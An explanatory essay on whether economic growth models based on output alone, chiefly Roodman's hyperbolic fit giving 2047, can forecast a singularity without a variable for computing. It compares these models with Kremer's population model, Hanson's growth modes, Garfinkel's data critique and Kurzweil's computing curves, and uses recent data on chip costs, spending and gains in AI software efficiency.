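# Whether economic growth models that omit computing progress can forecast a singularity

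## Growth curves, computing trends and the meaning of "singularity"

Economists who study long-run growth usually assume that the world economy will keep growing at a steady few percent a year. A smaller group of forecasters notes that growth has sped up over thousands of years as the economy has got bigger, and asks what would happen if this acceleration continued. They usually measure the economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fits a curve to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but does expect some sort of economic explosion if the historical pattern continues, and considers artificial intelligence (AI) its most plausible cause.

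The equation's only variable is GWP, so cheaper chips and better software can affect the forecast only through what they had added to world output by 2019. Roodman's explanation of the explosion is therefore a separate claim from the calculation of its date. How much this matters depends partly on which event a forecaster means by "singularity", since writers on the subject use the word for at least three.

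### Three events with one name

A mathematical singularity is the date at which a model's curve reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite, since the model will stop matching reality before then. Exponential models have the same limitation, as they often describe the start of a process very well until overcrowding or some other limit bends the curve into an S. A curve with a singularity can still be a good model if it fits better than equally simple models over some period.

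An economic singularity is a lasting rise in economic growth to far above historical rates. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets the threshold at 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in just under four years, whereas by Roodman's figures the doubling of gross world product that ended in 2019 took nineteen. An economy could grow at 20% a year for centuries without its output becoming infinite at any date.

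An intelligence explosion is a runaway improvement in AI itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing humans at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same again. This is a claim about what AI systems can do, and its effect on output depends on everything else that production needs. Ord points out that some recent models track how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, rather than intelligence, so in those models the size of the workforce explodes.

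Roodman's 2047 date is for a mathematical singularity, while Nordhaus's argument about computing concerns an economic one. Models in which AI systems do AI research start from an intelligence explosion, and they produce an economic singularity only with further assumptions about production. The charge of inconsistency is aimed at output-only models, in which future growth depends only on the past size of the economy or population. It applies when a forecaster calculates a mathematical singularity from such a model and then explains it by an intelligence explosion that the equation does not include.

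### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers the main types of growth:

dY/dt = kY^r

Here Y is output, dY/dt is the amount it is growing per year at a given moment, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the level of output affects its growth. If r = 0, the level has no effect and output rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth. If r = 1, the yearly increase is proportional to output, as with compound interest, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling output more than doubles its yearly increase, and growth is hyperbolic.

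If an economy has an output of 1 and at first grows by 0.02 a year, then k = 0.02. Each doubling takes the following number of years.

| Output rises from | r = 0 (linear) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 34.7 | 25 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 34.7 | 12.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 200 | 34.7 | 6.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 400 | 34.7 | 3.125 |
| 16 to infinity | no finite time | no finite time | 3.125 |

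Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. When r = 1, this factor is 1, so the doubling time is fixed. When r = 2, the factor is one half, and the doubling times 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... never add up to more than 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Any r above 1 also gives a finite total, because the factor is below 1, but the singularity can be far off. From the same starting point, it is 1/(k(r−1)) years away, which is 50 years for r = 2 and 500 years for r = 1.1.

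The hyperbolic economy in the table starts out growing at 2% a year. In year 45, when output has risen tenfold, its growth rate passes 20%, Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. This happens five years before the curve reaches infinity, so a forecast of the economic singularity could still be right even if it was quite wrong about those last five years.

Growth can also accelerate without a singularity. In Ord's example, which replaces Y^r with Y log(Y), doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum. Output grows as a double exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date. In general, a growth formula produces a singularity only if the total time taken by all the small steps upward is finite. This total is the integral of 1/f(Y), where f(Y) is the yearly increase at size Y. So evidence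 that growth has accelerated is not by itself evidence for a singularity, because the predicted date also depends on choosing Y^r as the formula.

### Inputs, technology and substitution

The equation treats the economy as a single unit. Economists usually break it into parts with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of inputs used. In a bakery, the ovens and mixing machines are capital, the bakers are labour, and the recipes and know-how are technology.

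Much depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a business changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to bakers' time. If the bakery responds by using 20% more machine time per hour of bakers' time, the elasticity is about 2. If it uses only 5% more, because somebody still has to shape the loaves, the elasticity is about 0.5.

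The dividing line is 1, and a standard formula with equal weights on machines (K) and bakers (L) shows why:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ)

Suppose there is one unit of each input at first, and the number of machines then rises a hundredfold while the number of bakers stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, and output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output not quite doubles, and adding more machines will never take it past double because the fixed number of bakers limits it. Nordhaus's conclusion depends on this same elasticity, with computing in place of the machines and all other inputs in place of the bakers.

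Technology differs from both because any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once, while an oven in use at one bakery is unavailable to others. In the 1950s Robert Solow built what became the standard growth model, in which technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman explains that this assumption keeps growth steady. But richer societies invest more in research, and once a model lets output feed back into technology, growth is no longer steady.

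Roodman's example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together make one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold. If technology stays at 1, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth.

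This feedback can produce an exponent above 1 within fairly conventional economics, and it doesn't require computers, since people can supply the ideas. Such a model includes computing partly as capital and partly as technology, but has no separate variable for it.

### Computing trends in 2025 and 2026

The missing line would contain computing progress, meaning the fall in the cost of computation over time and the growth in the amount in use. In Nordhaus's long series, the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, before the current boom in AI chips.

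The best source for recent years is the research group Epoch AI. Its *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the price-performance of AI chips, the amount of computation a dollar buys, rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and the cost of computation falls by about a third each year, which is slower than Nordhaus's average. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend, and the measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or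 some 32% a year, which is probably the safer number for a long projection.

The amount of computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total tripled during that year. Perhaps 16 million were already running, if installation takes about three months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

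Higher spending explains more of the growth in new computing capacity than cheaper chips do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year, or by a factor of 1.7. Multiplying this by the 1.49 for price-performance gives about 2.5, the growth in new capacity. The match is rough because the two figures cover different sets of buyers, but it suggests that larger budgets account for somewhat more than half of the growth.

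Spending on computing comes out of economic output, which Roodman does model. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of GWP. If that investment kept growing at 70% a year while the world economy grew at 3%, it would equal all of GWP in about nine years. Either the growth in spending slows well before then or the economy grows faster. Epoch AI concludes in the same analysis that the leading AI companies can keep quadrupling their computing every year only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

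Software progress is the hardest part to measure. Researchers estimate how much less computation it takes each year to train a system to a given level of ability. Effective compute is the amount of computation used multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a two- to sixfold gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects lower estimates, including one based on 231 language models, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7-fold per year. The estimates differ partly because the tenfold guess includes the refinement of models after their main training run, which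 most published estimates largely miss. The data are also poor, because companies often do not disclose how much computation they used, and models outgrow the tests too quickly for long comparisons.

These numbers are also harder to use in a growth model because the gains from hardware and software may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design used in current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so some of what looks like steady software progress may be the effect of running one old invention on more hardware. A growth model that treats hardware and software as independent would count those gains as software progress. Even without that problem, the range is very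 wide. A tripled stock of chips combined with a tenfold software gain gives thirty times as much effective compute in a year, while the ends of the 80% interval give six times and 150 times.

World output grows by a few percent a year, and forecasters disagree about how computing trends should affect forecasts of it. Roodman uses output alone, arguing that the size of the economy is a good indicator of its capacity to innovate. Critics answer that it is inconsistent to name AI as the cause of a growth explosion while leaving computing out of the calculation. Nordhaus treats computing as a minor influence on long-run growth unless it can replace the other inputs to production. Others, including Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose work Ord examines, build models that include computing and let AI systems do part or all of the research.

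## The case for forecasting from output alone

The best-known early forecast of this kind used population instead of output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to about two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their curve is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. This gives 2.7 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

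The curve had still fitted two thousand years of data, and that fit needs explaining. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the 2047 date, develops a point from the 1960 article. If two groups of people each grow by 1% a year, so does their total, even if they never meet. Exponential growth therefore requires no contact between people, but a growth rate that rises with total population does. The obvious explanation is that people copy one another's inventions.

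### More people, more ideas, more food

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) turned this into an economic model by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until people have just enough to live on, so better technology ends up supporting more people rather than richer ones. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that more people means more inventors. Since any number of people can share an invention, the two ideas together form a loop in which more people produce more inventions, more inventions produce more food, and more food supports more people.

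Let A be the level of technology and p the population. The amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and output is

Y = A × p^a, where a is below 1

Output per person is then A × p^(a−1), which falls as population grows. People multiply while output per person is above subsistence level, m, and die off while it is below. Population therefore settles where the two are equal:

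p = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a is two-thirds and the exponent, 1/(1−a), is 3. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people.

Now suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at a rate of g × p, where g is the contribution of one person. Putting the two results together gives

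growth rate of population = (g/(1−a)) × p

So the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the equation dY/dt = kY^r with population in place of output and r = 2. For example, if 100 million people improve their technology by 0.01% a year, the population grows by 0.03% a year. Once there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.02% a year and the population grows by 0.06%.

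Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to one million BCE. The growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. For 1800, when there were 900 million people, the line gives growth of 0.47% a year, and the actual average over the next fifty years was 0.58%. Starting from the 3 billion people of 1960, the same line implies that population becomes infinite after about 63 years, in 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

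Kremer calculates that if technology had sped up by itself, with population merely following, each doubling of technology would have had to make it grow eight times as fast to match the record. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate showed nothing like that increase.

Comparing modern countries doesn't fairly test the theory, because ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it is good at using technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. A fair test needs societies that could not copy one another. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all of them started with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more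 inventors and should have developed technology faster. Kremer gives these figures for about 1500, when contact resumed.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower, bone needles and a way of making fire. The last people on Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If population made no difference, the chance of the first four regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island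 included.

Still, this is a sample of only five landmasses, and the bigger ones also had more plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also fits the actual population densities less well than their ranking. To reproduce the density of the Old World in 1500, Kremer has to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in the worldwide data. Even then, the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. Kremer attributes some of the mismatch to poor estimates of the starting population and to differences in land quality.

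Kremer did not predict a singularity. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to better technology. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, richer families have fewer children, and population growth slows. More food then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology. Forecasters who want to keep a loop therefore need a quantity other than population that still feeds back into invention after families shrink. Total output is the natural candidate, since rich societies spend part of it on research.

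### Roodman's model

Roodman calculates gross world product by multiplying population by income per person. The population figures come mostly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used, and the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies a population of 4 million by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 the total is $73.6 trillion. The series has only 36 observations, thousands of years apart at first and about ten years apart after 1950. Roodman gives the oldest observations a third as much weight as the newest because they are more uncertain.

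The equation adds two things to the hyperbolic curve:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term sY^(1+B) is the familiar kY^r, with r = 1 + B. It represents the reinvestment of output, and growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. The term δY covers depreciation, such as lost skills and worn-out tools. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets its size. Shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, perhaps because the wheel was invented a thousand years early. In others, it still has not exploded by 5000 CE.

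Roodman then finds the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the actual history most probable, calculating the probability of each observation given the one before it. The best value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so r is about 1.55. Each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion year of 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever comes.

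These figures are far less certain than they sound. When B is above zero, an economy in this model either explodes or decays towards nothing, because growth never settles down in its equation. World output in 2019 was so large that decay would take an extremely unlikely run of bad luck, so its probability is tiny if the equation is right. The 16 years also depend on the equation being right, and they measure how precisely the data determine the median date, not how far luck after 2019 could move the actual date.

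Roodman also refitted the model to other versions of the data, including an older series of world output by the economist Bradford DeLong. DeLong (1998) started from Kremer's population figures and Maddison's estimates of income since 1820.

| Data used | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Older estimates all lowered, the oldest by a factor of 2.7 | 2050 |
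| Older estimates all raised, the oldest by a factor of 2.7 | 2043 |
| Series starting in one million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

The projected date of the explosion barely changes if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but it is much more sensitive to recent figures. Adding the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019 made the median date sixteen years later. The million-year series, with yearly figures after 1950, implies a 97.8% chance that humanity's ancestors would never have taken off. Roodman suggests that either we are the lucky survivors of a very unlikely history or the model leaves out something substantial, and says that it surely does leave a lot out.

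In another check, Roodman fits the model only to the data before a given date and compares its predictions with what happened next. World output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95% of the simulations that start from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier high values. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the predictions four times in a row. If the model were correct, output would land high or low at random, without such runs. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

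The recent shortfall in growth greatly affects the projected date. Leaving aside shocks and depreciation, a hyperbolic economy reaches infinity in 1/(B × its current growth rate) years. To get there by 2047, starting from 2019 with B at 0.55, the world economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled over the previous nineteen years, an average of 3.7% a year. At that starting rate, the formula gives about fifty years, which puts the singularity close to 2070. Roodman's equation uses the level of output and doesn't account for its recent growth rate.

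### Why one variable might be enough

Is this more than curve-fitting? Roodman argues that it is, because the hyperbolic curve is a special case of the standard growth models that descend from Robert Solow's. A continuous version of Roodman's own example, in which output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 once society reinvests in technology too, shows how the other variables disappear. Let X stand for labour, capital and skills together, so that Y = A × X. Suppose A and X both start at 1 and reinvestment adds cY to each of them every year. They then stay equal, so Y = A² and A = √Y. It follows that

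dY/dt = 2A × dA/dt = 2√Y × cY = 2cY^1.5

Technology and the other inputs drop out, leaving an equation in output alone. Its exponent is 1.5, very close to the 1.55 that Roodman estimates from twelve thousand years of data.

The example is artificially neat because A and X stay equal. Roodman shows that something similar happens in larger systems, provided every input both contributes to output and depends on it. If one input goes to infinity, each of the others must either do the same or collapse at the same moment, and close to that moment each follows its own one-variable curve. Earlier on, such a system is very hard to predict. Roodman simulated two economies that were identical except that one started with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills, and the other with 0.03107. The first explodes around 1800, and the second never escapes poverty. The random shocks in the one-variable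 model partly stand in for this unpredictability.

Growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find, so that a given research budget buys less progress as technology advances. In Roodman's illustrative economy, a doubling of technology would have to cut the yield of research by a factor of more than 500 to remove the tendency to explode. American data since 1930 suggest a factor of about 8. That would still delay the explosion substantially. Roodman's approximate formula gives a B of about 0.15 in this case, which would put an economy growing at 3.7% a year about 180 years from its singularity instead of 50.

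Roodman also places the burden of proof on those who expect steady growth. Solow's model assumes steady growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, but Roodman finds no theory that explains this steadiness as simply as the feedback loop explains acceleration. Population growth is often proposed as the underlying cause, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Without a good explanation, it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer trend.

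The main defence of leaving out computing, which follows from the algebra, is that gross world product already includes whatever computing had contributed by 2019. Computers are made out of output and add to output, like every technology before them. The same curve covers the plough, the printing press and electricity without a variable for any of them. On this view, a separate term for computing would count the same growth twice, first as computing and then as part of the output it helped produce.

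A forecaster can extrapolate from output alone and still name AI as the likely cause of an explosion. The loop in Kremer's model broke because extra output stopped leading to extra people. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, extra output can buy extra researchers again, and the old acceleration can resume. AI would then be one way for a very old process to continue, so a forecaster could be right about the acceleration even if wrong about AI.

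I think the defence is sound as accounting, but Roodman's own checks include an awkward precedent. The fit to data up to 1700 had no term for steam engines or factories, and it predicted too little output for 1820. Later refits were also too low for 1870 and 1913, so the curve captured the industrial revolution only after it had happened.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that starts to matter at extreme speeds. For instance, innovations spread instantly in the equation, whereas real ones take time. Allowing for delay makes future output finite, though it could still be enormous. The model also holds fixed the share of output that people invest, though they would surely respond to such upheaval. It leaves out natural resources as well. When Roodman adds a slowly renewing stock of resources that production uses up, the explosion comes about a thousand years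 earlier and then turns into a collapse.

Roodman therefore reads the result as evidence that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up, crash or do both. The model is meant as an "outside view", a prediction from the broad historical record that ignores the details of the present. It is meant to challenge the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman does not claim that it should override everything else, and 2047 is not his all-things-considered forecast.

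### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can support a different curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fits two million years of world output with a sum of exponentials, in which each term grows at its own constant rate:

Y = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t) + ...

In Hanson's model of world output, a large, slow-growing term dominates until a faster one that started out tiny overtakes it, and growth jumps to a new steady rate. Hanson calls the main modes hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. A second version lets the modes substitute for one another to different degrees. In it, farming replaces hunting, but industry and farming complement each other, so the transition to industry is smoother than the transition to farming.

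This account better fits the periods that Roodman's model gets wrong. In it, the burst of growth in the 19th century is the arrival of a new mode, and the steadier growth since then is typical of that mode. However, it has more adjustable parameters and doesn't explain why a new mode appears. Roodman points out that, taken literally, the sum implies that industrial growth was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too low to notice.

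Hanson suggests that if the pattern continues, a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time of days rather than years. He says the evidence suggests this only "weakly", which seems right, since three modes give just two transitions to generalise from. A later version of the paper, from 2000, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, puts the doubling time at roughly two weeks or less. Even a "slow" new mode that doubled output every two years would double it twenty times in forty years, and Hanson expects growth to hit fundamental limits within a few decades after that.

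Cold Takes concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but argues that either reading of history makes explosive growth this century plausible. The two curves are also more similar than they look, because if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the last, all future modes together take a finite amount of time, which again implies a singularity.

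Output would give more warning of a singularity reached through hyperbolic growth than of one caused by a new growth mode, as Hanson proposes. Hyperbolic growth speeds up gradually, so the economy should grow unusually fast for decades beforehand. A new mode would barely affect total output until it was large. If it doubled every two weeks, it would go from 1% of world output to half in about three months. If Hanson is right, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against a coming singularity, and anyone who wanted earlier warning would have to watch the new sector itself.

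### Whether the ancient data can decide between the curves

Choosing between smooth acceleration and sudden jumps requires knowing how growth behaved before 1800, the period with the worst data. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that these data are too poor to settle the matter. Nobody disputes that growth was much faster after the industrial revolution than before it, but a hyperbolic curve also requires growth to have sped up throughout the farming era. When Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, the estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth.

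The tables in Kremer show that whether population growth accelerated before industrialization can depend on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's main series uses 170 million. On those figures, population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.073% a year over the next sixteen hundred, a clear acceleration. But Kremer also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoints are 300 million people in the year 1 and 510 million in 1500. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growth would then have slowed slightly, from 0.043% a year before the year 1 to 0.035% a year between then and 1500.

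Other datasets provide less of a cross-check than their number suggests, because they depend on one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), research for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces these links. Maddison's estimates before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones. DeLong's use Kremer's population figures, which also come from McEvedy and Jones for most of the farming era. The income figures add little independent evidence. Roodman explains that DeLong inferred ancient incomes from a link between income and population growth observed after 1800. Roodman's own series fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. It therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans got richer after the Black Death.

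In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes and that the best model of the past may be less simple than a single curve. But Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model, where B is 1. A singularity requires only that B be above zero. Roodman adds that it is hard to say which model fits better until somebody writes a growth-modes model with explicit random shocks, so that the probability of the actual history can be calculated under each model.

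Roodman's test with higher and lower ancient figures addresses only part of the objection. It shifts all the old estimates in the same direction, by amounts that shrink smoothly towards the present. This shows that a general bias would hardly affect the predicted date, but not that the data can distinguish a smooth curve from a series of steps. That depends on the errors that differ from century to century.

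Roodman's last point is that someone who thinks the hyperbolic model is probably wrong, but gives it even a small chance of being right, should still put higher odds on extreme growth than a conventional forecast does. This is a good reason to take an explosion seriously, but it gives little support to the 2047 date, which depends on the smooth curve being correct and on recent slow growth being a temporary deviation from it.

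## The charge that such a forecast is inconsistent

Critics who call an output-only forecast inconsistent may mean that it contradicts itself, because it needs infinite output from finite computers, or that it ignores the best evidence about timing. Sceptics of explosive growth can also reverse the charge and argue that counting hardware would make an explosion look less likely. A forecast can be open to one of these objections but not another.

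### Finite hardware and infinite output

Roodman's equation has no variable for computing, so it cannot contradict itself about computing. A conflict appears only when a forecaster combines the equation with other beliefs. These four look incompatible:

- World output becomes infinite in 2047.
- AI causes the explosion, and AI runs on computers.
- Computing keeps improving at its measured rate.
- A finite amount of computing can support only a finite amount of output from AI.

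Computing price-performance would improve by a large but finite factor between 2026 and 2047 at either of two growth rates. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles 8.4 times, and a dollar in 2047 buys about 340 times as much computation as in 2026. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, a dollar buys about 4,300 times as much.

However, price-performance is not the amount of computing. The amount also depends on how much people spend. If the world spends a fixed share s of its output Y on computers, and a dollar buys P units of computation, then the computing bought in a year is

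C = s × Y × P

If Y becomes infinite, C does too, however slowly P grows. The table follows a simplified version of Roodman's curve, without shocks or depreciation, which reaches infinity in 2047. All quantities start at 1 in 2026, and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years.

| Year | Price-performance | World output | Computing bought per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2036 | 16 | 3.2 | 52 |
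| 2042 | 84 | 14 | 1,150 |
| 2046 | 256 | 250 | 65,000 |
| 2047 | 340 | infinite | infinite |

Output grows faster than price-performance from about 2040, but its total gain doesn't overtake that of price-performance until 2046, the last year of the path. The curve passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% annual growth around the end of 2037, when output has risen less than fivefold and price-performance about 27-fold. The measured hardware trend therefore doesn't rule out an economic singularity on this path. The path does imply an infinite number of chips, but that is no more impossible than the infinite output that pays for them. The table shows only that the beliefs are compatible. The curve already looks doubtful as a forecast, because it has the world economy growing by almost 9% a year in 2026.

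OpenAI's recent growth supports the point about spending. The company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Most of that growth came from building more capacity, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

Spending can also lower prices. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post from 2023, notes that larger factories and better manufacturing make computation cheaper even if chips get no faster. One reader suggested that competition alone could cut prices about tenfold, because Nvidia reportedly kept 80–90% of the sale price of its main AI chip as profit. Another found that the company's accounts for the year to January 2024 showed revenue of $61 billion, product costs of $17 billion and research costs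 of $9 billion. On those figures, prices could roughly halve before Nvidia made a loss, which would add one doubling of computation per dollar, or 2.5 years of the trend.

A commenter under the same post thought that a singularity in output might eventually require a similar trend in chips, but that output could grow for a while by adding more chips. This seems right for any finite stretch of the curve. A forecast would be contradictory only if the forecaster believed both that output will become literally infinite and that the stock of computers will stay finite, and Roodman does not believe the first.

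### Computing as a clock

A forecast can be free of contradiction and still ignore relevant evidence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long accused economists of ignoring such evidence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calls virtually all the economic models used in teaching, policy and forecasting "fundamentally flawed". He objects that economists project the recent pace of change in a straight line, and that their models include energy prices, commodity prices and investment in factories but "do not adequately model bandwidth, MIPs [millions of instructions per second], megabytes" and other kinds of information technology. He repeated the complaint about missing variables in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

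Kurzweil was criticizing the models behind American economic policy, and Roodman's curve is far from a straight line. But Roodman's model leaves out computing, so Kurzweil's complaint about missing variables applies to it.

Kurzweil's alternative has only a few parts. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to W, and people add to W in proportion to the total computing power in use. If spending on computers stays constant, then

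dW/dt = aW

and knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending grow at a fixed rate n, which gives

dW/dt = a × e^(nt) × W

Here the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the result is a double exponential, as in Ord's example. Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite" and uses "singularity" for change so fast that people without enhanced minds could not follow it. The curve Kurzweil fitted to 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers rises by a factor of about 165 million between 2026 and 2047 but remains finite.

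In this model, spending grows for reasons outside the equations. If better computers instead made society richer, so that spending rose in proportion to W^b, the equation would become dW/dt = aW^(1+b). This has the same form as Roodman's equation and reaches infinity whenever b is above zero. Kurzweil models how computing improves computing without including how wealth pays for it, while computers are missing from Roodman's model of how wealth creates more wealth.

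Neither omission invalidates a forecast in itself, but Roodman's matters more once AI is part of the explanation. In Kremer's account, falling birth rates ended the old feedback loop. If AI restores it, the explosion cannot start until AI systems can do much of the work of researchers. That date depends on progress in hardware and software, and twelve thousand years of output figures contain little information about it. If a forecaster names AI as the cause, that is a good reason not to estimate the date from output alone.

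It is less clear whether computing gives a better date. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. How far an error in the brain estimate would move that date depends on whether progress keeps speeding up. On Kurzweil's curve it does, so a brain that needed a thousand times more computation would delay the milestone by only about nine years, and one that needed a million times more by 17 years. With a steady doubling time of 2.5 years, the delays would be 25 and 50 years.

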